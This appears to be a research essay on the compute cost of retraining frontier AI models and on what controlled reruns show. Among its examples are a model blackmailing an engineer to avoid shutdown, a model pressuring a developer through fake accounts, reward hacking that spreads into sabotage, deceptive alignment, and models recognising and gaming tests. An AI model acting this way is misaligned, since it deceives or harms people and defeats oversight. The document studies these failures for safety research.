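Suppose a developer uses Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for a run of 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilisation, each chip completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run takes about 112 million chip-hours. At $2.25 per chip-hour, it costs about $250 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 47 days.

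Denain and Wu put the utilisation between 15 and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3.00. Across these ranges, the cost of the example varies from $120 million to $560 million, so the $250 million estimate is reliable only to within a factor of about two.

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because the model spends much of that stage producing attempts one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5 to 20%. If reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of a run's operations at 10% utilisation, and everything else runs at 25%, it makes up 22% of the cost. Counting operations alone therefore understates the cost of repeating this stage.

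The cost also depends on who owns the chips. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of frontier models first from rental prices, then from electricity and the loss of value on the developer's own hardware. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average. At that ratio, the $250 million run might cost a company with its own data centre about $125 million.

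The dollar figures in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) are now out of date. The paper put the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, the most expensive publicly announced runs at the time. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

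More recent figures suggest that this forecast was reasonable. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier* (2026), tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI. Under the assumptions in the worked example, that run would cost about $1.3 billion, or perhaps half that on the company's own chips. Both records leave out models whose developers have disclosed too little for an estimate, so larger runs may well exist.

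Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to figures from Anthropic's chief science officer reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That makes $250 million a fairly high estimate of the cost of retraining one of them from scratch. The same assumptions give $2.5 billion for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

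### What a rerun displaces

Final training runs take up a small part of a developer's research budget. Denain and Wu estimated the share at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs behind its released models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, models that were never released and other research.

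These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, it falls to about 12%. The shares also measure dollars spent rather than computing operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final training run does.

They still imply that a large developer could afford a rerun. OpenAI could have repeated every final training run behind its 2024 releases with about a tenth more research compute, and any one of them with less. Budgets are now much larger. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). At that rate, a $250 million rerun would cost as much as a little over two days of compute and infrastructure.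 Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the same rerun would equal less than two days of its compute spending.

Much of that money goes to serving customers, though, and a developer has a limited number of chips. Chips used for a rerun are unavailable for customers, other experiments or the next model. Comparing the rerun with Anthropic's research budget gives a better idea of how much other work it would displace. The company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as its research compute. One $250 million rerun would have used 6% of that.

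By coincidence, 6% is also about the share of research compute that Anthropic devoted to safety work during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If its safety researchers had received that share throughout 2025, one full rerun would have used all their compute for the year. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That is a fair defence of a small share for most safety work, but it doesn't apply to an experiment that repeats frontier training.

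Training a model again avoids much of the expense of research staff, which Cottier and colleagues found was 29 to 49% of the cost of developing the few models they examined in detail. Most of that work does not need repeating because the code, data and settings already exist. Engineers still have to watch the run and repair failures, but computing makes up most of the cost of a rerun.

Time is harder to save. With 50,000 chips instead of 100,000, the run in the example would take about three months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or by about half every three months. By the time the rerun finishes, the developer may have moved on to a considerably larger model. A developer that keeps pace with this growth can wait a year and repeat the run with only about a fifth of the compute used for its newest one,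 but the result will then apply to last year's model.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

Many questions about training can be answered without repeating the whole run. A developer who resumes from a checkpoint pays only for the stage that changes and the stages after it. To continue exactly as the original run did, the developer needs the training algorithm's running statistics and the run's place in the data as well as the weights. For a model with 380 billion weights, like the K2 Team's largest, all this takes up several terabytes, and storing it costs almost nothing compared with the run.

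Pretraining accounted for 89% of the tokens the K2 Team used to train its largest model before post-training. If every token cost the same, a developer who resumed training from the end of pretraining, instead of starting over, would save 89% of the combined cost of pretraining and midtraining. The real saving would be somewhat smaller because midtraining included long documents, which take more computing per token.

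Developers also do much of their deliberate shaping of behaviour in the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be "helpful, honest, and harmless", among other things. A developer who suspects that a particular reward has made a model less honest can remove that reward and rerun reinforcement learning without repeating pretraining.

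Suppose the developer wants to know whether adding certain documents in midtraining makes a model more honest. The experiment needs two conditions, with and without the documents, and several seeds for each, since a difference between two single models could be due to chance. Three seeds in each condition make six runs. Assume that the $250 million run divides into $200 million for pretraining, $20 million for midtraining and $30 million for post-training.

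| Where the change comes | Stages to repeat | One run ($ million) | Six runs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All three | 250 | 1,500 |
| Midtraining | Midtraining and post-training | 50 | 300 |
| Post-training | Post-training | 30 | 180 |

The developer would spend $1.5 billion and occupy 100,000 chips for about 280 days if it trained all six models from random weights. Starting each one from the end of pretraining cuts the cost to $300 million and the time to about 56 days. If the released model used exactly the same settings as one of the two conditions, it can serve as one of the six, and the costs fall to $1.25 billion and $250 million.

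The cheaper experiment tests a narrower question, because all six models share the same pretraining. The saving also depends on how the developer divides its spending. If post-training took half the money, or $125 million, six runs from the end of pretraining would cost at least $750 million. A smaller change to post-training, such as altering only the last round of demonstrations, may cost a tiny fraction of the $30 million.

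Outsiders can rarely resume training from a checkpoint. A university group can do so only if the developer releases the checkpoint and enough data and code to repeat the later training. Otherwise, it has to pretrain its own model, which in practice is much smaller.

### How many tests does a rerun buy?

The table gives a rough comparison of the cost of each test of one model with the cost of training the model again, either in full or from the end of pretraining. It uses the $250 million run as the example.

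| Test | Cost | Compared with a full rerun | Compared with a rerun after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, once | $4,400 | 1/56,000 | 1/11,000 |
| The same, eight times | $36,000 | 1/7,000 | 1/1,400 |
| 100 tasks of a billion tokens, eight times | $12 million | 1/21 | 1/4 |
| 3,000 misuse trials at $1 million | $3 billion | 12 times | 60 times |

The first two rows show the ordinary case. The Leaderboard's average includes some inexpensive models, so the newest and largest would cost more to test, but even at ten times the average, testing would cost far less than retraining. A developer also runs many more than nine benchmarks before a release, and pays specialists to look for dangerous behaviour by hand. Schons reports that safety testing typically receives a low single-digit percentage of the investment in a model. At 2%, that would be $5 million for the model in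 the example, or a fiftieth of the cost of a full rerun.

The $3 billion testing cost in the last row deserves less weight than its size suggests, because a developer would spend that much only if it chose to show that a rare event is rare among well-funded attackers. Drug companies face a similar calculation when they look for a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, and they also pay for each patient. For questions that a few thousand automated attempts can settle, AI developers still have an advantage of several thousand to one.

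That advantage does little to reduce the price of an experiment on training. Running the nine benchmarks eight times on each of the six models costs about $213,000. This adds 0.014% to the cost of training them if the six runs started from random weights, and 0.07% if they started from the end of pretraining.

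## What can retraining show that testing a finished model cannot?

Testers can reset an AI model, make a thousand identical copies and put the same situation to each copy with one detail changed. A doctor whose patient reacts badly to a drug cannot return the patient to the previous morning and try half the dose.

AISI made use of this after an incident in July 2026. During one of its hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated versions of the evaluation and also asked it what the task covered. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.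 It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers could not have found that mismatch in the log of the original incident, and finding it took no new training.

The investigation showed more about how Mythos 5 behaves than about which part of its training caused that behavior. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have noticed they were being tested. This ambiguity worries Karnofsky, and more of the same tests would not resolve it.

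### An agent that ran past the coin

The problem is older than today's language models. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps to collect a gold coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still tended to run to the end. Its learned goal, in the sense of what its behaviour consistently aimed at, was the end of the level.

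Testing the agent on levels like the ones it trained on could not have revealed this. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in a share *q* of the test levels, and an agent that heads for the end misses it in a fraction *m* of those. That agent succeeds in a share 1 − *qm* of levels, while an agent that seeks the coin succeeds in all of them. When *q* is zero, the two agents have identical scores however many levels are tested. If the coin moves in every level, ten levels are enough to tell the agents apart. With *m* at 0.8, the chance that the end-seeking agent collects all ten coins is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

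Cheap tests were therefore enough to catch the fault once somebody thought of moving the coin, but retraining shows where the fault came from. If the coin sits elsewhere in 5% of the training levels, an agent that always heads for the end loses 4% of the available reward, and training reinforces changes that recover it. Researchers can compare the retrained agent with the original to see whether the coin's fixed position produced the habit. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk to AI safety researchers, treats the coin as a problem developers can solve by varying the training until only the intended goal earns full reward.

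In another example from the talk, a program learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When researchers swap the colours, it sorts by colour every time, although sorting by shape would have worked just as well in training. Someone who has trained a few such programs can predict what the next one will do.

The speaker worries most about a model that knows what its developers want and does it to get through training, while aiming at something else. During training, it would behave just like a model that shared its developers' aims. Testers know which coincidence to break in the coin example, but to expose this model they would have to stage a situation that it mistook for a real opportunity to pursue its own aim, and it might recognise the staging.

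### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind researcher recounts that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour but had recognised that they were tests.

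Drug researchers deal with a similar problem by not telling patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because patients who know may feel and report different things. It is harder to keep a capable model from recognizing a test, since it can read the whole test.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of 0.4%. Now suppose that another model gives 3,000 clean results. By the rule of three, that would normally put its rate of misbehavior below 0.1%. But if it also suspected a test 96% of the time, only about 120 of those results would come from cases it took to be real, and 120 clean results are consistent with a rate as high as 2.5% in such cases.

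A real model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure, or without acting differently. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened with Mythos 5, which attacked people after reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

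Retraining does not remove the difficulty, because developers have to test the new model too. It helps more with the other weakness of tests, which is that a score does not show which part of training produced it.

### Changing one ingredient

A controlled rerun works like a drug trial with a placebo group. Researchers train two models the same way except for one ingredient, using the same starting weights where they can, and then give both models the same tests. If the results differ by more than chance would produce, the ingredient caused the difference, at least for models trained in that way. Drug trials need many patients partly because patients differ from one another, whereas two models can start out as exact copies.

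Researchers can also vary two ingredients at once. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Earlier work had found that a student can pick up a teacher's bad behaviour even from harmless-looking text. In those experiments the teacher usually both wrote the text and supervised the student, so nobody could tell whether the text or the supervision passed the behaviour on.

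Askin and colleagues trained two teachers from the same open model, Qwen3-14B, one to give harmful medical tutoring and the other to write misleading summaries of texts about sport. They then had each teacher supervise students on text from either teacher. The table gives the share of the students' answers that were misaligned, averaged over four kinds of request.

| Supervising teacher | Text from the medical tutor | Text from the sports summariser |
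|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summariser | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the source of the text moved the rate by less than four points, while changing the supervisor moved it by 35 to 40. But students of a different open model picked up less than half as much bad behaviour from mathematics problems as from a broad range of ordinary requests, even though there were six times as many problems.

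These experiments take little computing time because they use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model. A run that created a bad model took Askin and colleagues between 20 and 75 minutes on a single chip.

Developers can run the same kind of comparison on their own training. Anthropic has done so for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as making software tests pass without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never called for, including attempts at sabotage. AISI has since reproduced this result outside Anthropic.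 Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three changes to training that worked against the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The third is the most informative, because the model kept cheating but the wider misbehaviour largely went away. The damage must therefore have depended on how the training presented the cheating as well as on the cheating itself. Askin and colleagues note that a more obvious remedy, filtering the episodes of cheating out of the training data, did not remove the misalignment. Testing only the model from the original run could not have shown either result.

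Knowing how misalignment spreads can also help testers decide where to look. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on bad examples for each combination of three subjects and four tasks, then tested every model on all 12 combinations. Bad behaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A developer who finds harmful medical tutoring in the training data should therefore check the model's finance tutoring before its summaries of medical texts.

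### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic devised a fictional scenario in which an AI learns that engineers are about to shut it down and has the means to blackmail one of them. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause.

They considered three explanations. First, the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Second, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of training, such as those that build its abilities. Third, the safety training consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered a model acting by itself with software tools, so in such situations the model might have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories.

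In a test of the finished model, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the third explanation. Kutasov and colleagues then trained Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They averaged the results of three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens (million) | Misaligned |
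|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | about 3 | 19% |

Every example in the first training set shows a model refusing a temptation much like the ones in the tests, yet training on these examples hardly helped. The second set shows the same refusals with more reasoning about why to refuse. A reader would have found the right behaviour in both sets, and only training on them showed how much more effective the second was.

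The advice examples are more surprising because they matched the largest set of refusals with about a twenty-eighth of the text, despite being very different from the tests. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it in a chat. Their quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate went back up to 19%.

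The comparison also showed that a model can do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on refusals reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on similar scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. On that test alone, it would have looked about as safe as the later Claude Opus 4.5, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

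Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the gap in safety training largely caused the problem. Their evidence is good but incomplete, because a remedy can relieve a symptom that its absence didn't cause, as aspirin does for headaches. They also found that the improvements survived reinforcement learning, and that even a model without the special training became better aligned during it. This counts against the idea that safety training was rewarding blackmail. But that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it has little bearing on whether training for other abilities caused the problem. To find out, they would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with and without the suspected tasks, and MacDiarmid's results give some reason to try.

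In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later training. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear.

Researchers disagree about how far such fixes carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results on ten specific faults, including deception and sycophancy. AI agents devised short rounds of post-training, each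 lasting about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These findings can be reconciled. Deception and sycophancy have public benchmarks, so the agents could keep trying until their scores improved, but nobody has a comparable benchmark for character. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they say they have no systematic evidence on how well their methods work as models get larger.

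### Reaching back to pretraining

The experiments on distillation, reward hacking and blackmail all start from a pretrained model. Researchers have to pretrain several models to find out whether pretraining makes a model easier to corrupt later. Askin and colleagues did this with very small models. They invented a language in which every question has two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer is the last item in a sequence and the other is the first. They called one kind of answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither is harmful.

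The researchers pretrained four models with the same settings and varied only the share of misaligned answers in the data, which was 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100%. They then trained each model to give aligned answers everywhere. Finally, they trained it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area and measured how often it gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

When those eight steps used the easiest task, the models gave misaligned answers in 15 to 18% of other cases, whatever the pretraining mixture. With the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% in the model that had seen the fewest misaligned answers to about 15% in the model that had seen only misaligned ones. The eight steps might have worked better on the second model, but that cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate in other cases also rose as a share of the misaligned rate on the trained task, from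 20 to 37%.

Some of this difference may be chance, because only one model was trained on each mixture. The models also have little in common with Claude. Each has roughly 100 million weights and was pretrained on about 250 million tokens. Pretraining one takes about ten minutes on a single H800 chip and costs less than a dollar, by the formula used earlier for frontier runs. Askin and colleagues call the same experiment on large language models computationally prohibitive, and they leave open whether the pattern would hold in those models. Four runs at $250 million each would cost a billion dollars, and repeating them with other seeds would cost more.

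### Mistakes that a second run exposed

Retraining can also mislead when researchers change more than they meant to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. The first round made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. About 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to cure it, and the cure seemed to last because the second round of risky advice had little effect.

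The sound answers in the first experiment were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the training with answers of similar length, most of the instant recovery disappeared and they could corrupt the recovered model again. Without this retraining, a developer might have concluded that emergent misalignment is shallow and that brief training on good examples protects a model against it. Every model in the first experiment had learned from the same mismatched answers, so testing those models could not have separated the effect of good advice from the effect of long answers.

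A model can still recover if it is trained on more good examples. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, a full round of 4,100 good examples brought emergent misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the examples came from a different subject or task.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar confusion in comparisons between datasets. Earlier studies had reported that bad advice on medicine, finance or sport corrupts models more effectively than insecure code does. But the datasets differ in format as well as subject, since the advice comes as conversation and the code as a program to complete. Li and colleagues kept the content and changed the format, for example by turning a question about favourite music into a request for a function that returns a favourite style. Misalignment rates were 52.5% lower on average in the code format,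 so some of the apparent effect of subject matter was due to format.

A comparison group can also show that a suspected cause explains only part of an effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most popular or the least popular answer to each. Both sets of answers caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular caused more. Without the models trained on popular answers, the researchers could easily have blamed the whole effect on bad answers.

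Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, which controls how strongly training adjusts the weights at each point in the run. They hoped to find one that would let a model learn the narrow material equally well with less damage elsewhere. Some schedules seemed to do better at first, but the advantage shrank as they tested each model on more questions. Without this cheap extra testing, they might have wrongly concluded from the retrained models that those schedules were better.

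### Looking inside the model

Retraining would matter less if researchers could read a model's learned goals directly. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, usually through its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the CoinRun agent's activations tracked the end of the level but not the coin, a researcher could in principle identify its learned goal without moving the coin or training a second agent.

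Some results suggest that measurements taken before fine-tuning can partly predict its effects. Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues measured how far its activations on a given question lay from its average activations on the training questions. Questions closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, which inflates the average, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to account for 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards.

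Both teams had to fine-tune models to check the predictions. The distance measure also requires knowing which data to measure from. A developer could use it to spot a risky dataset before training, but it would be less help in tracing a model's misbehavior to one of thousands of possible causes.

Other internal signs have been less reliable. Earlier researchers had identified a "misalignment direction", a pattern of activations that accompanies bad behaviour, and found nearly the same pattern in models corrupted with different data. Li and colleagues compared such patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The patterns from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from the medical model and a model trained on insecure code scored −0.04. The medical model misbehaved less when the researchers removed its own pattern, but more when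 they removed the insecure-code pattern. Rao and colleagues looked for an abrupt turn in the weights that an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw a turn in the first round of training on risky advice but not in later rounds, so it was a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

Interpretability has done better with questions about one particular model. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activations that accompanied Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, which lets testers see how it behaves when it is less suspicious. Methods like this will matter more if models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

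Two leading teams have adopted more modest aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar move at Anthropic, from trying to understand models fully to monitoring them and tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, one recent tool, known as NLAs, is good enough to suggest hypotheses in audits before release, though auditors should confirm them by other means.

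A good source of hypotheses could still save a developer a lot of money. Suppose a developer suspects ten ingredients of post-training and wants to remove each in turn, training every version with three seeds. Including the unchanged version, that makes 33 runs, which would cost about $1 billion at the $30 million per run assumed earlier for repeating post-training. If interpretability narrowed the list to two suspects, nine runs would be enough, at a cost of $270 million.

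## How much do models differ when only the random seed changes?

Training every version of a model with three seeds triples the cost of an experiment. The extra runs are worthwhile only if models trained identically except for the seed can differ enough to mislead someone who has seen just one of them. They often can, though this depends heavily on what researchers measure.

Differences between models trained with different random seeds matter to anyone who wants to know what the training method tends to produce, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model can ignore them, because every user gets an exact copy of the model the developer tested.

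### What the seed changes

In pretraining, the seed can change the starting weights, the order of the text, and which documents appear together in a training sequence. The software used to train the PolyPythias models shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so each run used the same text in different combinations.

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the random seed determines less than it does when a model is trained from scratch. The seed still determines the order of the training examples. In LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the seed also sets the starting values of some of the added weights.

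Chance matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts, which are partly random. If the model happens to find a shortcut early in one run and is rewarded for it, the algorithm makes that shortcut more likely in later attempts. In a run with a different seed, the model may never find that shortcut.

A finished model's answers also vary by chance, since the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Testers can average this out by asking more questions. But even ten thousand answers from one training run reveal little about models trained with other seeds, just as ten thousand blood pressure readings from one patient reveal little about how a drug affects other people.

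Suppose some bad behaviour occurs in 10% of answers on average across runs, and the rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from run to run. If testers collect *n* answers from each of *k* runs, the standard error of their estimate of the average is

√(σ²/*k* + *w*/(*kn*))

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, 0.05, and *w* is the variance of a single answer within a run, about 0.09. With 10,000 answers from one run, random variation in the answers adds an error of only 0.3 points, but the total error is still 5 points because runs differ. Taking 1,000 answers from each of ten runs reduces the total error to 1.6 points with the same amount of testing.

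### Runs that came out alike

Van der Wal and colleagues studied the 50 PolyPythias models, 45 of which they trained themselves. The models have between 14 million and 410 million weights. Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Two runs, both among the ten largest models, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. In both, the prediction error spiked during training.

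Models with similar scores can still disagree on many individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. For a question with four equally popular options, this means two runs choose the same one about five times in eight.

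Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the runs at each size gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)]

where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities two models give to token *s*, and the sum covers every possible token. The divergence is zero when the models agree completely and grows as they move apart.

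The runs barely changed relative to one another for the first 16 training steps. They then quickly became more alike until about step 256, as every model learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they became less alike as each model started to use context in its own way, although all of them were getting better at prediction. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest never really did.

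A large model in this study has 410 million weights, so the trend may not continue up to frontier scale. Runs converged on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended training further apart than they started. Dangerous situations are presumably rare in training text too, but the finding about rare words may not apply to rare situations.

Reinforcement learning can also produce results that vary little between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming-contest problems, repeating the training with three seeds. They compared a strict reward, which required a program to pass every test, with a loose one, which required it to pass only the tests with small inputs, where slow programs can still pass. Their models with 32 billion weights solved 61.7% of problems after training with the loose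 reward and 61.6% with the strict one, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.5 and 0.2 points. With three runs, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that the best and worst are at most a point apart.

The kinds of failure varied more across seeds than the success rate did. Under the strict reward, 49.0% of attempts at hard problems crashed or gave a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The reward still had a clear effect. Programs were too slow in 17.3% of attempts after loose training and 8.7% after strict training, and those figures varied by only about a point across seeds. But every run started from the same checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show what a different pretraining seed would change.

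### Similar scores and different behaviour

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Google language model, on the same data. The copies scored about the same on the standard test set but differed widely on unfamiliar examples. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger cites this result in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* as evidence that details of a training run can matter a lot.

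Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different random seeds. They tested each model on sentences where it had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, such as a doctor or a nurse. Accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. They also measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's bias for each of 60 occupations and the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on which model they tested, a researcher could have concluded that BERT hardly absorbs such stereotypes or that it absorbs them strongly.

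Part of the spread came from a classifier that the researchers had to train on top of each model, but they found that the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation in gender bias among their runs and attributed it to unreliable benchmarks. A test with only 60 occupations may also be unreliable.

Sellam and colleagues then trained each of the 25 models a little further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The improvement was clear despite the differences between models because the researchers could compare each model with its own earlier version. They also pretrained 25 new models on the swapped text from the beginning, and these averaged 0.19. The further drop from 0.26 to 0.19 could easily have been chance, even with 25 runs on each side. Resuming from shared checkpoints therefore gave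 a clearer result and took less compute.

Sometimes the test score itself is unstable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing datasets and training recipes, they retrained one version with new seeds.

| Seed | Score | Logic questions | Answers not in the requested form |
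|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point accuracy gap between runs that differed only in random seed was larger than any difference the researchers had been trying to explain, so they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down. They kept only one effect on accuracy, of 6.9 points, because it rested on 15 separately trained models. Yet all three runs had learned to reason in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

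Kirouane and Petrocheilos worked out how many runs a reliable comparison would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

runs, where σ is again the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. A difference of one point would take about 400. If σ were 0.5 points, as in the programming study, six would be enough. Unfortunately, three runs give only a rough idea of σ. The 95% interval around the Greek study's 4.4 points extends from 2.3 to 27.7.

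In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They wanted its written reasoning to influence its decisions, so they compared a reward for correct decisions with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. To measure that dependence, they kept only the first half of the reasoning and checked whether it kept the model closer to its original decision than meaningless filler did.

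| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

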